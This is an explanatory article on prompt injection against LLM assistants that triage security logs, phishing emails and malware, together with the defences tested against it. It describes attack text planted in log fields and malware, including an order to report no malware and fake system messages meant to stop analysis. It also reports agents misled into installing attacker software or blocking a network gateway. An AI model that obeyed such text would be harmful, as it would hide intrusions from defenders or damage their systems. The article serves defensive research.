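# Security controls for LLM-assisted security analysis: isolating untrusted inputs, allow-lists and sandboxed tool calls

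## LLM-assisted security analysis and the hostile inputs it reads

A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of intrusion. It works mainly from logs, the records that web servers, login systems, mail gateways and individual machines keep of each event. Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers these logs in one searchable store and raises an alert when they match a suspicious pattern, such as a hundred failed logins in a minute. An analyst then triages the alert, judging whether it is a false alarm, a nuisance or the start of a break-in that needs an immediate response. There are usually far more alerts than the analysts can read.

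Much of security analysis consists of reading untidy text and writing a short judgement about it, which large language models (LLMs) do quickly. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists summarisation and alert triage among the tasks that operations centres increasingly give to models. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) describes a common design in which software fetches a batch of logs or alerts, passes it to the model, and asks for a label, a summary or a recommended response. Microsoft Security Copilot and Google's Security AI Workbench are commercial examples. Some teams use agents at every stage of the work, up to autonomous response, as Seymour describes in *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference.

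Besides logs, models read emails that employees have reported as possible phishing and judge whether the sender is after passwords or money. In code review, they check changes to a program for weaknesses or planted back doors. Malware analysis is the most laborious of these jobs. The analyst runs a decompiler, which turns a compiled program back into approximate source code, and then works out what the program does. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes how models came to be used in this work, first as helpers inside the analyst's software, then to explain decompiled code automatically, and most recently as agents that operate the analysis tools, sometimes with permission to run commands on the analyst's machine.

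An attacker may have written much of the content in this list. *Untrusted content* is any content whose author the defender does not control, whether or not anyone means harm by it. *Hostile input* is untrusted content that an attacker wrote or altered and that the analysis system reads as evidence. For example, a customer's mistyped username in a login record is untrusted content, but the same field becomes hostile input when an intruder fills it with a sentence addressed to the model.

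### Why a model receives instructions and evidence as one text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how probable each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Crawford, Phillips and McClure, in *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, describe the calculation in terms of *n* query tokens, q₁ to qₙ, and the *m* response tokens that the model has already produced, r₁ to rₘ. The model draws the next token from

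P(rₘ₊₁ | q₁, …, qₙ, r₁, …, rₘ).

The query tokens include the operator's instructions, the analyst's question and every log line or file the software has pasted in. No term in the expression indicates who wrote each token.

The context window is the maximum length of this sequence. The model keeps no separate memory of a conversation, so the surrounding software resends the whole record with each query. In the experiments of Crawford and colleagues, that record held a long message of standing instructions, tool descriptions, the earlier exchanges and the decompiled program, and it needed a window of about 20,000 tokens even for small test programs. If a hostile sentence enters the record early, the model therefore reads it again at every later step unless the software removes it.

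A model by itself only produces text. To let it act, developers write functions such as "search the logs" and put a description of each into the context. When the model's output contains a *tool call*, which is a request in the agreed format, the surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the context, and the model continues. Each result can contain text by an unknown author, and that text can influence which call the model makes next.

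Older software can also confuse data with commands. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into a web form, and a badly written site passes it to the database, which executes it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database cannot interpret the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix because they only ever predict the next token. Developers can mark which text is data, or train a model to prioritise the operator's instructions, but he regards both as attempts to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He concludes that developers may never fully eliminate the problem.

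His argument shows that the boundary is missing, but only testing can show how often a particular model will follow a particular piece of hostile text. Test results vary widely.

### Indirect prompt injection and the confused deputy

The term *prompt injection* dates from 2022, and at first it mostly described users typing overriding commands into a chatbot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the attacker can be someone other than the user. If an application retrieves web pages, emails or documents and gives them to a model, anyone who can write to those sources can give the model instructions remotely. They called this *indirect prompt injection*, which means placing text in material that a model will read in order to change what the model does or concludes. They demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, against code-completion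 tools and against test applications built on GPT-4, and they compared having a model process untrusted text to running a stranger's program.

The delivery routes they listed already covered much of what a security team reads. An attacker can leave text on a public page for a search to retrieve, hide it in a code repository that other programmers import, or email it straight into an automated spam filter. The consequences they listed included data theft, false summaries, unauthorised calls to other software, and making the model useless to its owner. The demonstrations showed that these attacks were possible in 2023 but did not measure how often they happened.

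The consequences can be so serious because an LLM can act as a *confused deputy*, an older term in computer security for a program that someone with less authority tricks into misusing its own. For example, a user who cannot change the accounts department's files might persuade a print service to overwrite them, because the service has permission to write to any folder. A programmer can correct an ordinary confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf it acts. David C suggests treating an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", because the analyst's request and the attacker's text reach it in the same form and it has no dependable way to perform that check. He therefore advises assuming that hostile text will sometimes succeed, and planning for the worst that someone with direct access to the model's tools could do.

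### The triage assistant

The running example is a *triage assistant*, a model that reads alerts and files for a mid-sized company's operations centre. It has four tools.

- It can search the logs.
- It can fetch a web address, for example to look at a link from a reported email.
- It can run a script, for example to decode an obscured command or unpack a file.
- It can close an alert or isolate a machine, which means cutting the machine off from the network.

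The assistant can read the alert queue, the whole log store, reported emails with their attachments, and the notes on earlier cases. These contain information useful to an intruder, such as the names of internal machines, staff usernames and the state of current investigations. The logs may also contain passwords and access keys that programmers carelessly let their software record.

The first attacker to plan for is the one Pandey and Bhujang assume, who can send traffic to the company's public services but has no account or internal access and cannot edit the logs afterwards. This attacker knows that a model processes the logs but not the exact wording of its instructions. Even so, they can choose a surprising amount of what the assistant reads.

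| Evidence | Text the attacker can choose | Values the defender's software fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Web server log | Requested address, user agent, referring page | Time, status code |
| Login log | Attempted username, domain name | Time, result, machine that received the attempt |
| Log of domain-name lookups | The name looked up | Time, machine that made the lookup |
| Reported email | Subject, body, attachments, displayed sender name | Time of receipt, lines that the company's mail server adds |
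| Suspicious file | Strings, function names, comments in a script | Size, hash (a fingerprint computed from the file's bytes) |

The user agent is the line of text a browser uses to identify itself to a website, and the visitor's software can send anything there. Anyone can also enter text in the username field, because a failed login doesn't require an account. LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* describes a test of whether such fields can hold enough text for a persuasive message. A consultant at the security company found Windows documentation that gave a 20-character limit for usernames, but when he submitted 120 characters as the username and another 120 as the domain, the failed-login record kept all 240.

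Source addresses fall between the two columns. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues note in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* that an attacker can influence the network address that a log records, but only within a fixed format, which leaves no room for prose. Compiled files have more room for text. The compiler discards a programmer's comments, so they never reach the analyst, but it keeps text strings that the program uses. Crawford and colleagues found that the decompiler Ghidra passed up to 2,048 characters of such a string to the model before cutting it off.

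The data in the right-hand column is safer than the data in the left only until a model summarizes the log. In three demonstrations with three unnamed models, LevelBlue's consultant put text in a log field he controlled and made each model's summary give a false source address, even though the same record contained the true one. An analyst who read only the summary would have investigated the wrong machine.

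An attacker who has already taken over a computer can write much more. *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Nakajima's talk at the Black Hat Asia 2026 conference, describes a test of a forensic agent connected to Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from many machines at once. The intruder controls one of those machines and plants text in its list of scheduled tasks, one of the first places investigators check for signs of a lasting foothold. The agent's tool then passes the text to the model. For the triage assistant, any file name, running command or scheduled task from a compromised machine therefore counts as attacker-controlled input.

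### Four harms

Hostile input can make the triage assistant return a false benign verdict, abort its analysis, leak data or take a harmful action. The first two can happen even if the assistant has no tools. A leak requires a route out of the system, and a harmful action requires a tool that changes something.

#### A false benign verdict

An attacker can make the assistant conclude that an attack is harmless and close the alert, or advise a human to close it. Pandey and Bhujang studied only this kind of damage, with a model that had no tools, and measured success rates from zero to 96 percent depending on the wording and the task. A summary that omits or downplays the attack has the same effect on a busy reader. Attackers can also make the assistant flag harmless activity. Nakajima made his forensic agent report a legitimate Microsoft Edge update task as malicious and give invented reasons.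 A team that pursues such a lead has less time for the real intrusion.

A sample called Skynet was the first publicly documented malware to use this method to seek a false verdict. Someone in the Netherlands uploaded it anonymously in early June 2025 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. The program looked half-finished. It checked whether it was running inside an analyst's test environment, gathered some information about the computer and set up a connection through the Tor anonymity network, but it only printed the data it collected. It also contained a string telling any model that read the code to forget its earlier instructions, take on a different task and reply that it had found no malware.

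Check Point Research gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1. Both ignored the string and continued the analysis. The company found the wording clumsy and guessed that the author may have written it out of curiosity or as a joke. The failure of one crude message against two models is weak evidence that models in general are safe. The sample matters more because it shows that by mid-2025 at least one malware author expected a model to read the code.

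#### An aborted analysis

An attacker benefits even if the assistant stops its analysis before reaching a verdict. The alert stays unread in the queue, and if the surrounding software treats "no result" as low priority, the effect is the same as a benign verdict.

A year after Skynet, a much more serious program pursued the same aim. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes an implant for Apple computers that gives its operator an interactive command line and can steal browser data, command histories and a copy of the user's keychain, where macOS stores passwords. The researchers link it with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The file contains a block of about 3.5 kilobytes with 38 fake system messages. They report expired tokens, exhausted memory, a full disk and repeated operation failures, and give false warnings about injection and the analysis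 itself. According to SentinelLABS, the messages are meant to make an LLM-based triage tool abort, shorten or refuse its work.

The block copies the format such a tool would use to present material to its own model, including the markers that separate the sample from the tool's messages. If the imitation works, text from inside the malware appears to come from the analysis software. Gaslight's author described a broken working environment and left the model to draw the conclusion, whereas Skynet's author gave the model an order. The false warnings about injection also make defense harder, because an assistant set to stop at the first sign of tampering would do what this attacker wants.

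SentinelLABS gives no measured success rate for the 38 messages. The conventional engines on VirusTotal did not detect the sample when SentinelLABS wrote its report, but those engines match files against known patterns and do not read prose, so their failure is not evidence of whether the messages work. The case does show that a capable and probably state-aligned developer tried to disrupt LLM-assisted analysis. SentinelLABS also mentions leaked Shai-Hulud campaign code that includes a string meant to stop Anthropic's Claude Code from analysing it.

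#### A data leak

A model that can read confidential records and send data out can leak those records to a stranger. Greshake and colleagues foresaw this for personal assistants that read email, look up private data and write replies. In the triage assistant, the obvious way for data to leak is through the tool that fetches a web address. Requesting a page sends the full address to whoever runs the server, so if the address contains a password, they receive it regardless of what the server returns.

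Sensitive data can also leave through tools that people don't usually think of as communication channels. Velociraptor has a function that sends collected evidence to an outside AI service for comment, and Nakajima describes how an attacker could use it to send sensitive data to a destination of their own. He measured success rates only for attacks that hid evidence, so his work doesn't show how reliably this one would succeed.

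#### A harmful action

In the fourth case, the assistant uses its authority against the organisation it serves. The most detailed public study comes from a neighbouring field, IT operations, where Pasquini and colleagues examined agents that read logs and performance data to find the cause of a fault and then repair it. They sent faulty requests to a test application, a small social network, so that its error log would record text from the requests. The resulting surge of errors set off an alert, which triggered the agent, running on GPT-4o. The agent looked at performance figures for four steps and read the logs at the fifth. There it found a ready-made explanation of the fault and a suggested repair, which was to add a new software source, chosen by the attackers, and upgrade the web server from it. The agent adopted both the diagnosis and the repair.

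The injected text in this experiment offered a plausible answer to the question the agent was already trying to answer, without ordering it to disregard anything. The researchers found that this worked, whereas their agents mostly treated ordinary injected commands as suspicious. The agent also strengthened the false diagnosis by adding the server's exact version number, which the attackers had not supplied. This accurate inside detail would have given a human supervisor more reason to approve the agent's proposal.

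Xuan Dong Nguyen reports what he believes is the first complete demonstration of an attack through logged text on a working detection-and-response system, in which a model reads logs and sets firewall rules with no human in between. The logged text led the undefended system to take a harmful privileged action in three of eight scenarios. In one of them, the system caused an outage by blocking the company's own network gateway. The results show that logged text can affect firewall rules outside a simulation, but eight scenarios with one model and one installation are too few to estimate how often this would happen elsewhere. The triage assistant's fourth tool gives it a comparable power to isolate servers, and isolating the wrong one during business hours could do more harm than many intrusions.

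### Why security evidence is harder to read safely than ordinary documents

Attackers can reach an LLM that reads security logs more easily than one that summarises web pages or office files. A summarising assistant mostly reads text written without malicious intent, so an attacker must plant text where a user will later retrieve it, and may wait a long time. Pandey and Bhujang call security logs a "zero-cost" delivery channel because the defender's systems record hostile traffic by design. A request that probes a website for a weakness can also contain an instruction for the model to ignore that request.

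Pasquini and colleagues consider delivery harder than in the usual web setting because an outsider cannot tell which parts of a request the target will record. They used an automatic tool that tried every field it could reach, and 120 requests to the social network left 29 records containing the attackers' text. Sending the text is easy, but getting it into a particular record takes persistence or luck. Errors improve the odds, because well-built software records failed operations in detail to help investigators. An intruder who wants the model to read the text also has no reason to avoid detection, because suspicious activity is what prompts an investigation.

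Defenders cannot avoid hostile text by recording less, because a log that omits what the visitor sent is a poor record of an attack. *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, a 2026 paper on automated investigation, says that cloud providers should record such strings faithfully, even though doing so carries the attacker's words to every program that reads the log. The paper adds that decoys, fake resources that defenders set out to attract intruders, increase the exposure. An intruder who finds a decoy that accepts new files can take their time writing text, knowing that a defender will read it.

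The triage assistant has to look most closely at material that seems manipulated, which a document assistant could discard, because a sentence addressed to the model is itself a sign of an attack. Nakajima points out that forensic tools also tend to run with high privileges, since they must access every part of a machine to collect evidence. Some of the organisation's most powerful software is therefore often exposed to its most hostile inputs.

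Outside attackers are at a disadvantage because they usually cannot see the model's instructions or its answer, and real logging systems may shorten or rearrange what they send. David C thinks an attacker will probably have to refine the attack, and he advises defenders to record the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls and to treat failed calls as a possible early sign of an attack.

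## Marking untrusted text inside the prompt

The easiest way to isolate untrusted text is to leave it in the model's context and label it as data. The software that builds the prompt encloses each log field or email in markers, and the operator instructs the model to analyse the text between the markers and never obey it. Pandey and Bhujang list such labels as a common engineering response to injected text, since a team can add them without retraining the model or changing its SIEM software. This is also the weakest form of isolation, because nothing outside the model enforces the label.

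### Delimiters, field tags and escaping

A delimiter is a character or string that marks where a piece of text begins or ends. For a web request, the triage assistant's software might put an opening tag with the field's name before the user agent and a closing tag after it. The tags separate the text the visitor sent from the values the company's server filled in, a distinction that is lost in a line of text without tags.

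An attacker can include a closing tag in a field such as the user agent, so that the text after it appears to be outside the data, where the operator's instructions go. To prevent this, the software escapes each field before inserting it, replacing every character that could form part of a tag with a harmless equivalent. Web developers similarly escape angle brackets so that a browser displays them instead of interpreting them.

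The software can also pick a new random marker for every request. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) recommends this, assuming that the attacker has already read the whole prompt. If the marker has *k* characters from a set of *N*, one guess succeeds with probability 1/*N*ᵏ, or about one in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. The developer of the Gaslight implant copied an analysis tool's fixed markers, which random markers would have prevented. Neither technique stops text that persuades the model without reproducing the real marker.

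### Spotlighting

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft coined the term *spotlighting* for three ways of making the source of a text more obvious to a model. Each changes the text and adds an instruction that explains the change.

- Delimiting puts markers at the start and end of the document.
- Datamarking puts a special character between all the words, so that the signal runs through the whole document.
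- Encoding converts the document to base64, a standard notation that leaves no readable words, and the model decodes it as it works.

They tested these defences on 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing an order to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. Without a defence, GPT-3.5-Turbo obeyed in 50 to 60 percent of its summaries. A warning in the instructions hardly changed that rate, and delimiters cut it by about half. Datamarking reduced it to 3.1 percent and encoding to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, the rate was 8.0 percent with datamarking and 1.8 percent with encoding. They advised against using delimiters alone, because anyone who learns the prompt can imitate them. Adding worked examples of ignored injections also brought the rate below 5 percent, but they distrusted that result because the examples resembled the test attacks.

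The two stronger methods, replacing spaces with a marker and encoding the text, are awkward to use on security evidence. A web address or an obscured command may contain no spaces, so it would carry no markers. Hines and colleagues suggest inserting markers at random positions instead, but in a log these would split file paths and hashes. Encoding depends on the model decoding the text accurately, which GPT-4 did and GPT-3.5 did not. An error of one digit in a decoded network address would send an analyst to the wrong machine.

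Their scoring also counted an attack as successful only if the model abandoned its task altogether. A security team would want a broader definition, because an intruder benefits even from a summary that merely plays down the evidence.

Recent results are much less encouraging. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on two openly available models, Google's Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3. They used AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which the tool results contain injected instructions. With spotlighting, the attack success rate rose from 39.5 to 43.9 percent for Gemma and fell from 11.7 to 11.4 percent for Nemotron. Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, lowered the rates to 34.1 and 6.3 percent, but it also cut Gemma's score on a separate test of ordinary tool use from 57.0 to 33.0.

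The two studies show that a team cannot assume the 2024 figures will hold for a new model. They do not show that spotlighting has become less effective, because hijacking an agent's tools is a different goal from making a model print a keyword. Microsoft uses spotlighting with hardened system prompts and a detection product called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

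### Labels tested on security logs

Pandey and Bhujang tested field tags on the kind of evidence the triage assistant reads. They generated log entries for several types of attack, including SQL injection, login attempts with stolen passwords, and suspicious scanning, and mixed them with harmless traffic. Each condition had 200 entries, 120 of them malicious, and every malicious entry had hostile text in one field that an outsider could fill. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then classified each entry, summarised it or recommended a response.

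The hostile text took four forms: an open order to ignore earlier instructions, a false claim of authority, forged structure that imitated the end of the data or a finished verdict, and an order disguised as encoded data. The researchers tested each form on three tasks, with no defence and with each of three defences, for a total of 48 conditions. The first defence used field tags and a warning that the values were untrusted. The second added a scrubber that replaced suspicious keywords before the text reached the model. The third kept the tags but replaced the scrubber with *constrained output*, which limits the answer to a few fixed choices, such as "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious".

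An attack succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign or advised against acting on it. For summaries, it succeeded if the model accepted the injected instruction, left out the malicious activity, or concluded that the activity was benign when the log showed otherwise.

| Defence | Mean success, all texts and tasks | False authority, classification | Forged structure, summary | Forged structure, recommendation |
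|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Field tags | 17.3% | 15% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags and keyword scrubbing | 13.2% | 22% | 27% | 8% |
| Tags and constrained output | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 10% |

The open order never produced a benign classification, and the disguised order failed in every task. Including these failures in the means makes the defences look better than they are, since an attacker would use whichever text works best. The most successful text still worked on 33 percent of classifications, 38 percent of summaries and 20 percent of recommendations under constrained output, and on 22, 35 and 21 percent with keyword scrubbing. Constrained output has the lower mean but no clear advantage against an attacker who uses the best text. Pandey and Bhujang put the margin of error for the main rates at 7 to 9 percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. They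 did not test scrubbing and constrained output together.

#### Why summaries are the weak point

The model makes one decision when it classifies an entry, but to summarise the entry it has to decide which facts matter, which to leave out and how to express doubt. Hostile text can influence any of these decisions. Forged structure never made the undefended model write an explicit "benign" label in a summary, but in 96 percent of cases the summary omitted the attack, described it too mildly or concluded that no action was needed. Software that searched the summaries for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

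The instruction disguised as encoded data serves as a rough control. It never caused a misleading summary, which shows that GPT-4o mini could report the attacks, so the forged structure probably caused the omissions.

In the undefended condition, the software listed the fields without tags, but the model still treated a forged closing tag as the end of the evidence. Escaping would have changed the tag's characters, but it would not stop an attacker from announcing the end of the data in ordinary words.

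#### Why fixed choices do not repair a misled reading

Constrained output limits what the model can write after reading the log. This keeps the attacker's prose out of the report and is also useful when one model passes results to another. But "benign" remains a permitted answer, and a false claim of authority can still lead the model to output it.

The false claims succeeded 33 percent of the time with tags and constrained output, compared with 15 percent with tags alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model has a narrow choice of verdicts, its deference to the claimed authority leads it to choose "benign" more often. This is plausible because a longer answer leaves room for doubt, but they did not run an experiment to isolate the cause.

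The study tested only one model, which was already old in 2026. Its logs were synthetic, without the truncation and rearrangement found in real logs, and the attacker could not revise the text after seeing a response. A newer model might resist these attacks better, and a persistent attacker might succeed more often. The researchers also built a simulated analyst from earlier published results. It predicted that overt commands would suppress 92 percent of malicious entries in the undefended classifier, but the real figure was zero. A team that relies on published rates could be just as wrong, so it needs to repeat the test with its own model and logs.

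### Training models to rank instructions by source

A label in the prompt is more useful if the model's developer has trained the model to respect it. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an *instruction hierarchy*, a rule for deciding which instruction prevails when two conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's current order, which puts system messages from the model's provider first, then messages from the application's developer, then the user's messages, and finally tool results.

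They define the rule with sets. Let B₀ contain every possible response, and let Cᵢ contain the responses that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th source, counting down from the highest. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. For example, if the developer forbids revealing a password and a log entry contains an instruction to reveal it, the model can't follow both, so it ignores the instruction in the log.

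#### StruQ and SecAlign

Two other methods from 2024 focus on separating instructions from data. In *StruQ* (2024), a program in front of the model puts the trusted prompt and the untrusted data into separate parts of a "structured query". Reserved tokens mark the parts, and training with these markers teaches the model to take instructions only from the prompt. In a stricter kind of escaping, the program removes these tokens from the data, as *May I have your Attention?* (2025) explains, so an attacker cannot insert a real marker.

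*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the separation but changes the training. The developer collects pairs of responses to the same contaminated input, one following the trusted instruction and the other following the injected one, and trains the model to prefer the first. In its tests, an automated search for effective attack text succeeded against undefended models in 89 and 97 percent of cases. The success rate under SecAlign was less than a quarter of the rate under StruQ. However, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that these early results came mainly from one injected instruction, to print a fixed phrase. Its own tests with the same kind of search gave markedly different results.

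#### Current results

Dhouib and colleagues tested a later version, SecAlign++, against attacks that did not adapt to the defence. It reduced the attacks' success rate on AgentDojo from 39.5 to 1.1 percent for Gemma and from 11.7 to 4.0 percent for Nemotron, far more than any prompt wording they tried. But when nobody was attacking it, Gemma's task completion rate fell from 84.5 to 77.3 percent on AgentDojo, and from 61.7 to 45.6 percent on AgentDyn, where tool results may contain legitimate instructions that the agent needs.

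Some of the failures occurred because training had taught the model to distrust directions in tool results, including useful ones. In one task, the undefended model used its tools to fetch a verification code and completed an authorised password change, while the trained model stopped and asked the user for the code, despite instructions to finish alone. For the triage assistant, a comparable failure would be refusing to open a suspicious archive with the password given in the accompanying email.

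Their own method, RAISED, is meant to avoid this drawback by training a copy of the model to match the original. The original model solves a task with clean tool results, and the software records its probabilities for each next token. The copy then gets the same task with injected text added, and training minimises the difference between its probabilities and the recorded ones. The copy learns to continue as if the injection were absent, while still using everything else in the tool result. With RAISED, 1.0 percent of attacks on Gemma succeeded on AgentDojo, and the model completed 83.5 percent of tasks when there were no attacks.

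Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions. For each task, they wrote a high-ranking rule that a short program could check, and an attacking model searched for messages that would make the current version of GPT-5-Mini break it. They also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. They then paid 127 people to attack the original and trained models, offering bonuses for success and letting them revise their attempts. The attackers defeated the original model on 36.2 percent of tasks and the trained one on 11.7 percent. On a fixed internal test of injected tool results, the share of attacks resisted rose from 44 to 100 percent, which shows that fixed attacks are much easier to resist than attacks from people who keep trying.

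The same study found that prompt-level additions did not simply add to the benefits of training. Repeating the instructions after the untrusted text made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. In the trained model, some measures of this kind produced a small gain in robustness with a larger loss of capability, and others reduced both.

Recent system cards, the test reports that developers publish with their models, show rapid but uneven progress. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports how often attacks succeeded against browser agents that used extended reasoning and had no external safeguards. The success rate fell from 31.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 3.70 percent for Opus 5. It was 29.7 percent for Mythos 5 and 0.93 percent for Sonnet 5.

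Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from another benchmark, in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, 16.5 percent against Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published these figures for its own and its competitors' models, and none comes from testing models as they read security logs. Comparing different developers' system cards is even harder because, as VentureBeat notes, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks on one kind of connection to outside data.

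### Whether a label creates a boundary

A language model has no equivalent of a parameterised query, so the markers separate trusted from untrusted text only if the model's behaviour respects them. Supporters of these methods nonetheless describe the markers as a trust boundary. Hines and colleagues compare the model's single stream of text to early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as callers' voices, so people could manipulate the network by imitating the tones. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel, but current language models offer no straightforward way to do that.

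Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether a model's internal activity reflects the boundaries that tags mark. They placed identical passages of web text in system, user, tool and other tags, and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. When they applied it to a conversation in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, the style of the text determined the result and the tags made almost no difference. The classifier gave text written in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of being reasoning of 85 percent under the correct tags, 83 percent with no tags, and 85 percent under user tags.

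This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the measured confusion was lowest to 70 percent where it was highest. In a separate test, the researchers rewrote hostile text to remove its imitated style while keeping its argument, and the success rate fell from 61 to 10 percent. They conclude that current defences rely largely on recognising familiar attacks. If so, a low attack success rate on a standard benchmark is weak evidence that a model will resist an unfamiliar attack. They did not test the 2026 models with the lowest published attack success rates, which may be less prone to this confusion.

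Even a model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly could give a false verdict. Suppose the operator asks the assistant to label each login record, and a username field contains an instruction to label it benign. Under the literal rule of Guo and colleagues, the two instructions are compatible because "benign" is one of the labels the operator allows. The operator can add that labels must be accurate, which creates a conflict whenever the record is malicious. But the model can detect that conflict only if it has already classified the record as malicious, and a false claim of authority works by changing that classification. Such a claim may contain no instruction, as when a field states that the security team has approved the login. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes ranking instructions from the related problem of separating instructions from data.

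### The triage assistant with labelled evidence

Suppose an intruder guessing passwords on the company's remote-login server enters a username claiming that the attempts are an approved test. The assistant's software tags the username as text from the visitor, escapes any markup in it, and tags the time and result as values from the server. These tags give the assistant a basis for treating the claim as unreliable, which it would lack if the whole record arrived as one untagged line. In Pandey and Bhujang's classification test, tags of this kind cut the success rate of such claims from 68 to 15 percent.

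Labels also help with text written for people rather than models. Hines and colleagues describe "accidental" injection, in which a model acts on instructions meant for a human reader. A phishing email consists largely of such instructions, for example to follow a link or confirm a password. Tagging the email as evidence makes the assistant less likely to follow those instructions and fetch the link.

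How much protection a 15 percent success rate provides depends on what the attacker needs. If the intruder makes a hundred guesses and the assistant classifies each one separately, it would still label about 85 as malicious and the alert would stand. If the assistant instead closes the alert based on one summary of the whole incident, one manipulated summary can hide all hundred guesses. The company should therefore use the separate classifications to decide whether to close an alert, and treat the summary as a reading aid.

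An intruder needs only one success to leak data or cause a harmful action, and can keep sending requests. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model. When the model operated a graphical interface as an agent without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. The labels do not change the assistant's permissions, so if hostile text misleads it, the assistant can still use all four of its tools.

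## Filters that look for injected instructions

A *filter* is a separate check that blocks, edits or flags text that seems to contain an injected instruction. Labelled text stays in the model's context, but if a filter blocks a username, ordinary software keeps it out of the context, so the model can't follow any instruction in it. Detecting an attack is less reliable than blocking the text once it is detected, because attackers can reword their instructions.

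### Rules, classifiers and model judges

Keyword rules are the simplest filter. The software searches each field for phrases common in known attacks, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, and for oddities such as a username of several thousand characters. The rules take almost no computing power and an analyst can read them, but a reworded attack gets past them. The scrubber that Pandey and Bhujang tested on security logs used rules of this kind.

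A trained classifier is a small language model that has learned from examples of harmless and hostile text. It gives each text *x* a score *s*(*x*), and the software flags the text if *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*, where *t* is a threshold the team chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) explains that Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and PIGuard all work this way and differ only slightly in size and training data.

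A model judge is an LLM that checks whether a text contains an attack. It can catch a request that uses no suspicious phrase, because it evaluates the text's meaning. However, each check adds a model call, and hostile text can cause errors in the judge, as it can in any other model.

A team can place these filters at several points. An input filter scans an alert before the triage assistant reads it. A tool-result filter scans the log entries and web pages returned by the assistant's searches and fetches, since much of the hostile input arrives through them. An output filter checks the assistant's summary, verdict or proposed action before anyone relies on it.

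*Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype security operations centre that used keyword and length rules to check logs as they arrived in Wazuh, an open-source SIEM program. Google's Gemma 3 model then checked each alert for injected instructions before analysing it, and checked its own answer afterwards. The researchers planted 20 hostile texts in alerts about events such as a cleared audit log or a changed user account. The rules caught 3 and Gemma caught 18. Of the two that Gemma missed, one was an attempt to misuse a tool and the other overrode the model's instructions.

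The gap between 3 and 18 is large enough to show that rules alone are a poor defence against reworded attacks. The judge's detection rate is much less certain, since the exact 95 percent confidence interval for 18 out of 20 runs from about 68 to 99 percent. Gazani and colleagues also give no false-alarm rate for harmless alerts, which matters because a judge that blocked everything would have caught all 20 attacks.

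The output check required a well-formed answer with one of four actions: block an address, delete a file, kill a process or do nothing. This stops invented commands, but as with any fixed list of answers, a misled model can still choose the wrong one, here "do nothing".

### How log formatting hides an attack

In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested commercial filters on an agent similar to the triage assistant. The agent reads cloud logs, diagnoses a fault and runs commands to repair it. Shah wrote 42 texts and stored them in real Amazon cloud services among realistic entries. Ten were harmless controls and 32 contained a planted command, usually presented as a repair step from a company runbook. Eight models read each text five times. The test software intercepted every command, so none ran.

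Shah also varied the agent's instructions. In one condition the agent could investigate and fix problems, and in another he told it to report its findings without fixing anything. The table shows the share of the 160 attack trials for each model.

| Model | Ran the planted command word for word | Ran any dangerous command | Noticed the injection | Ran the planted command when told not to fix anything |
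|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 9% | 0% |
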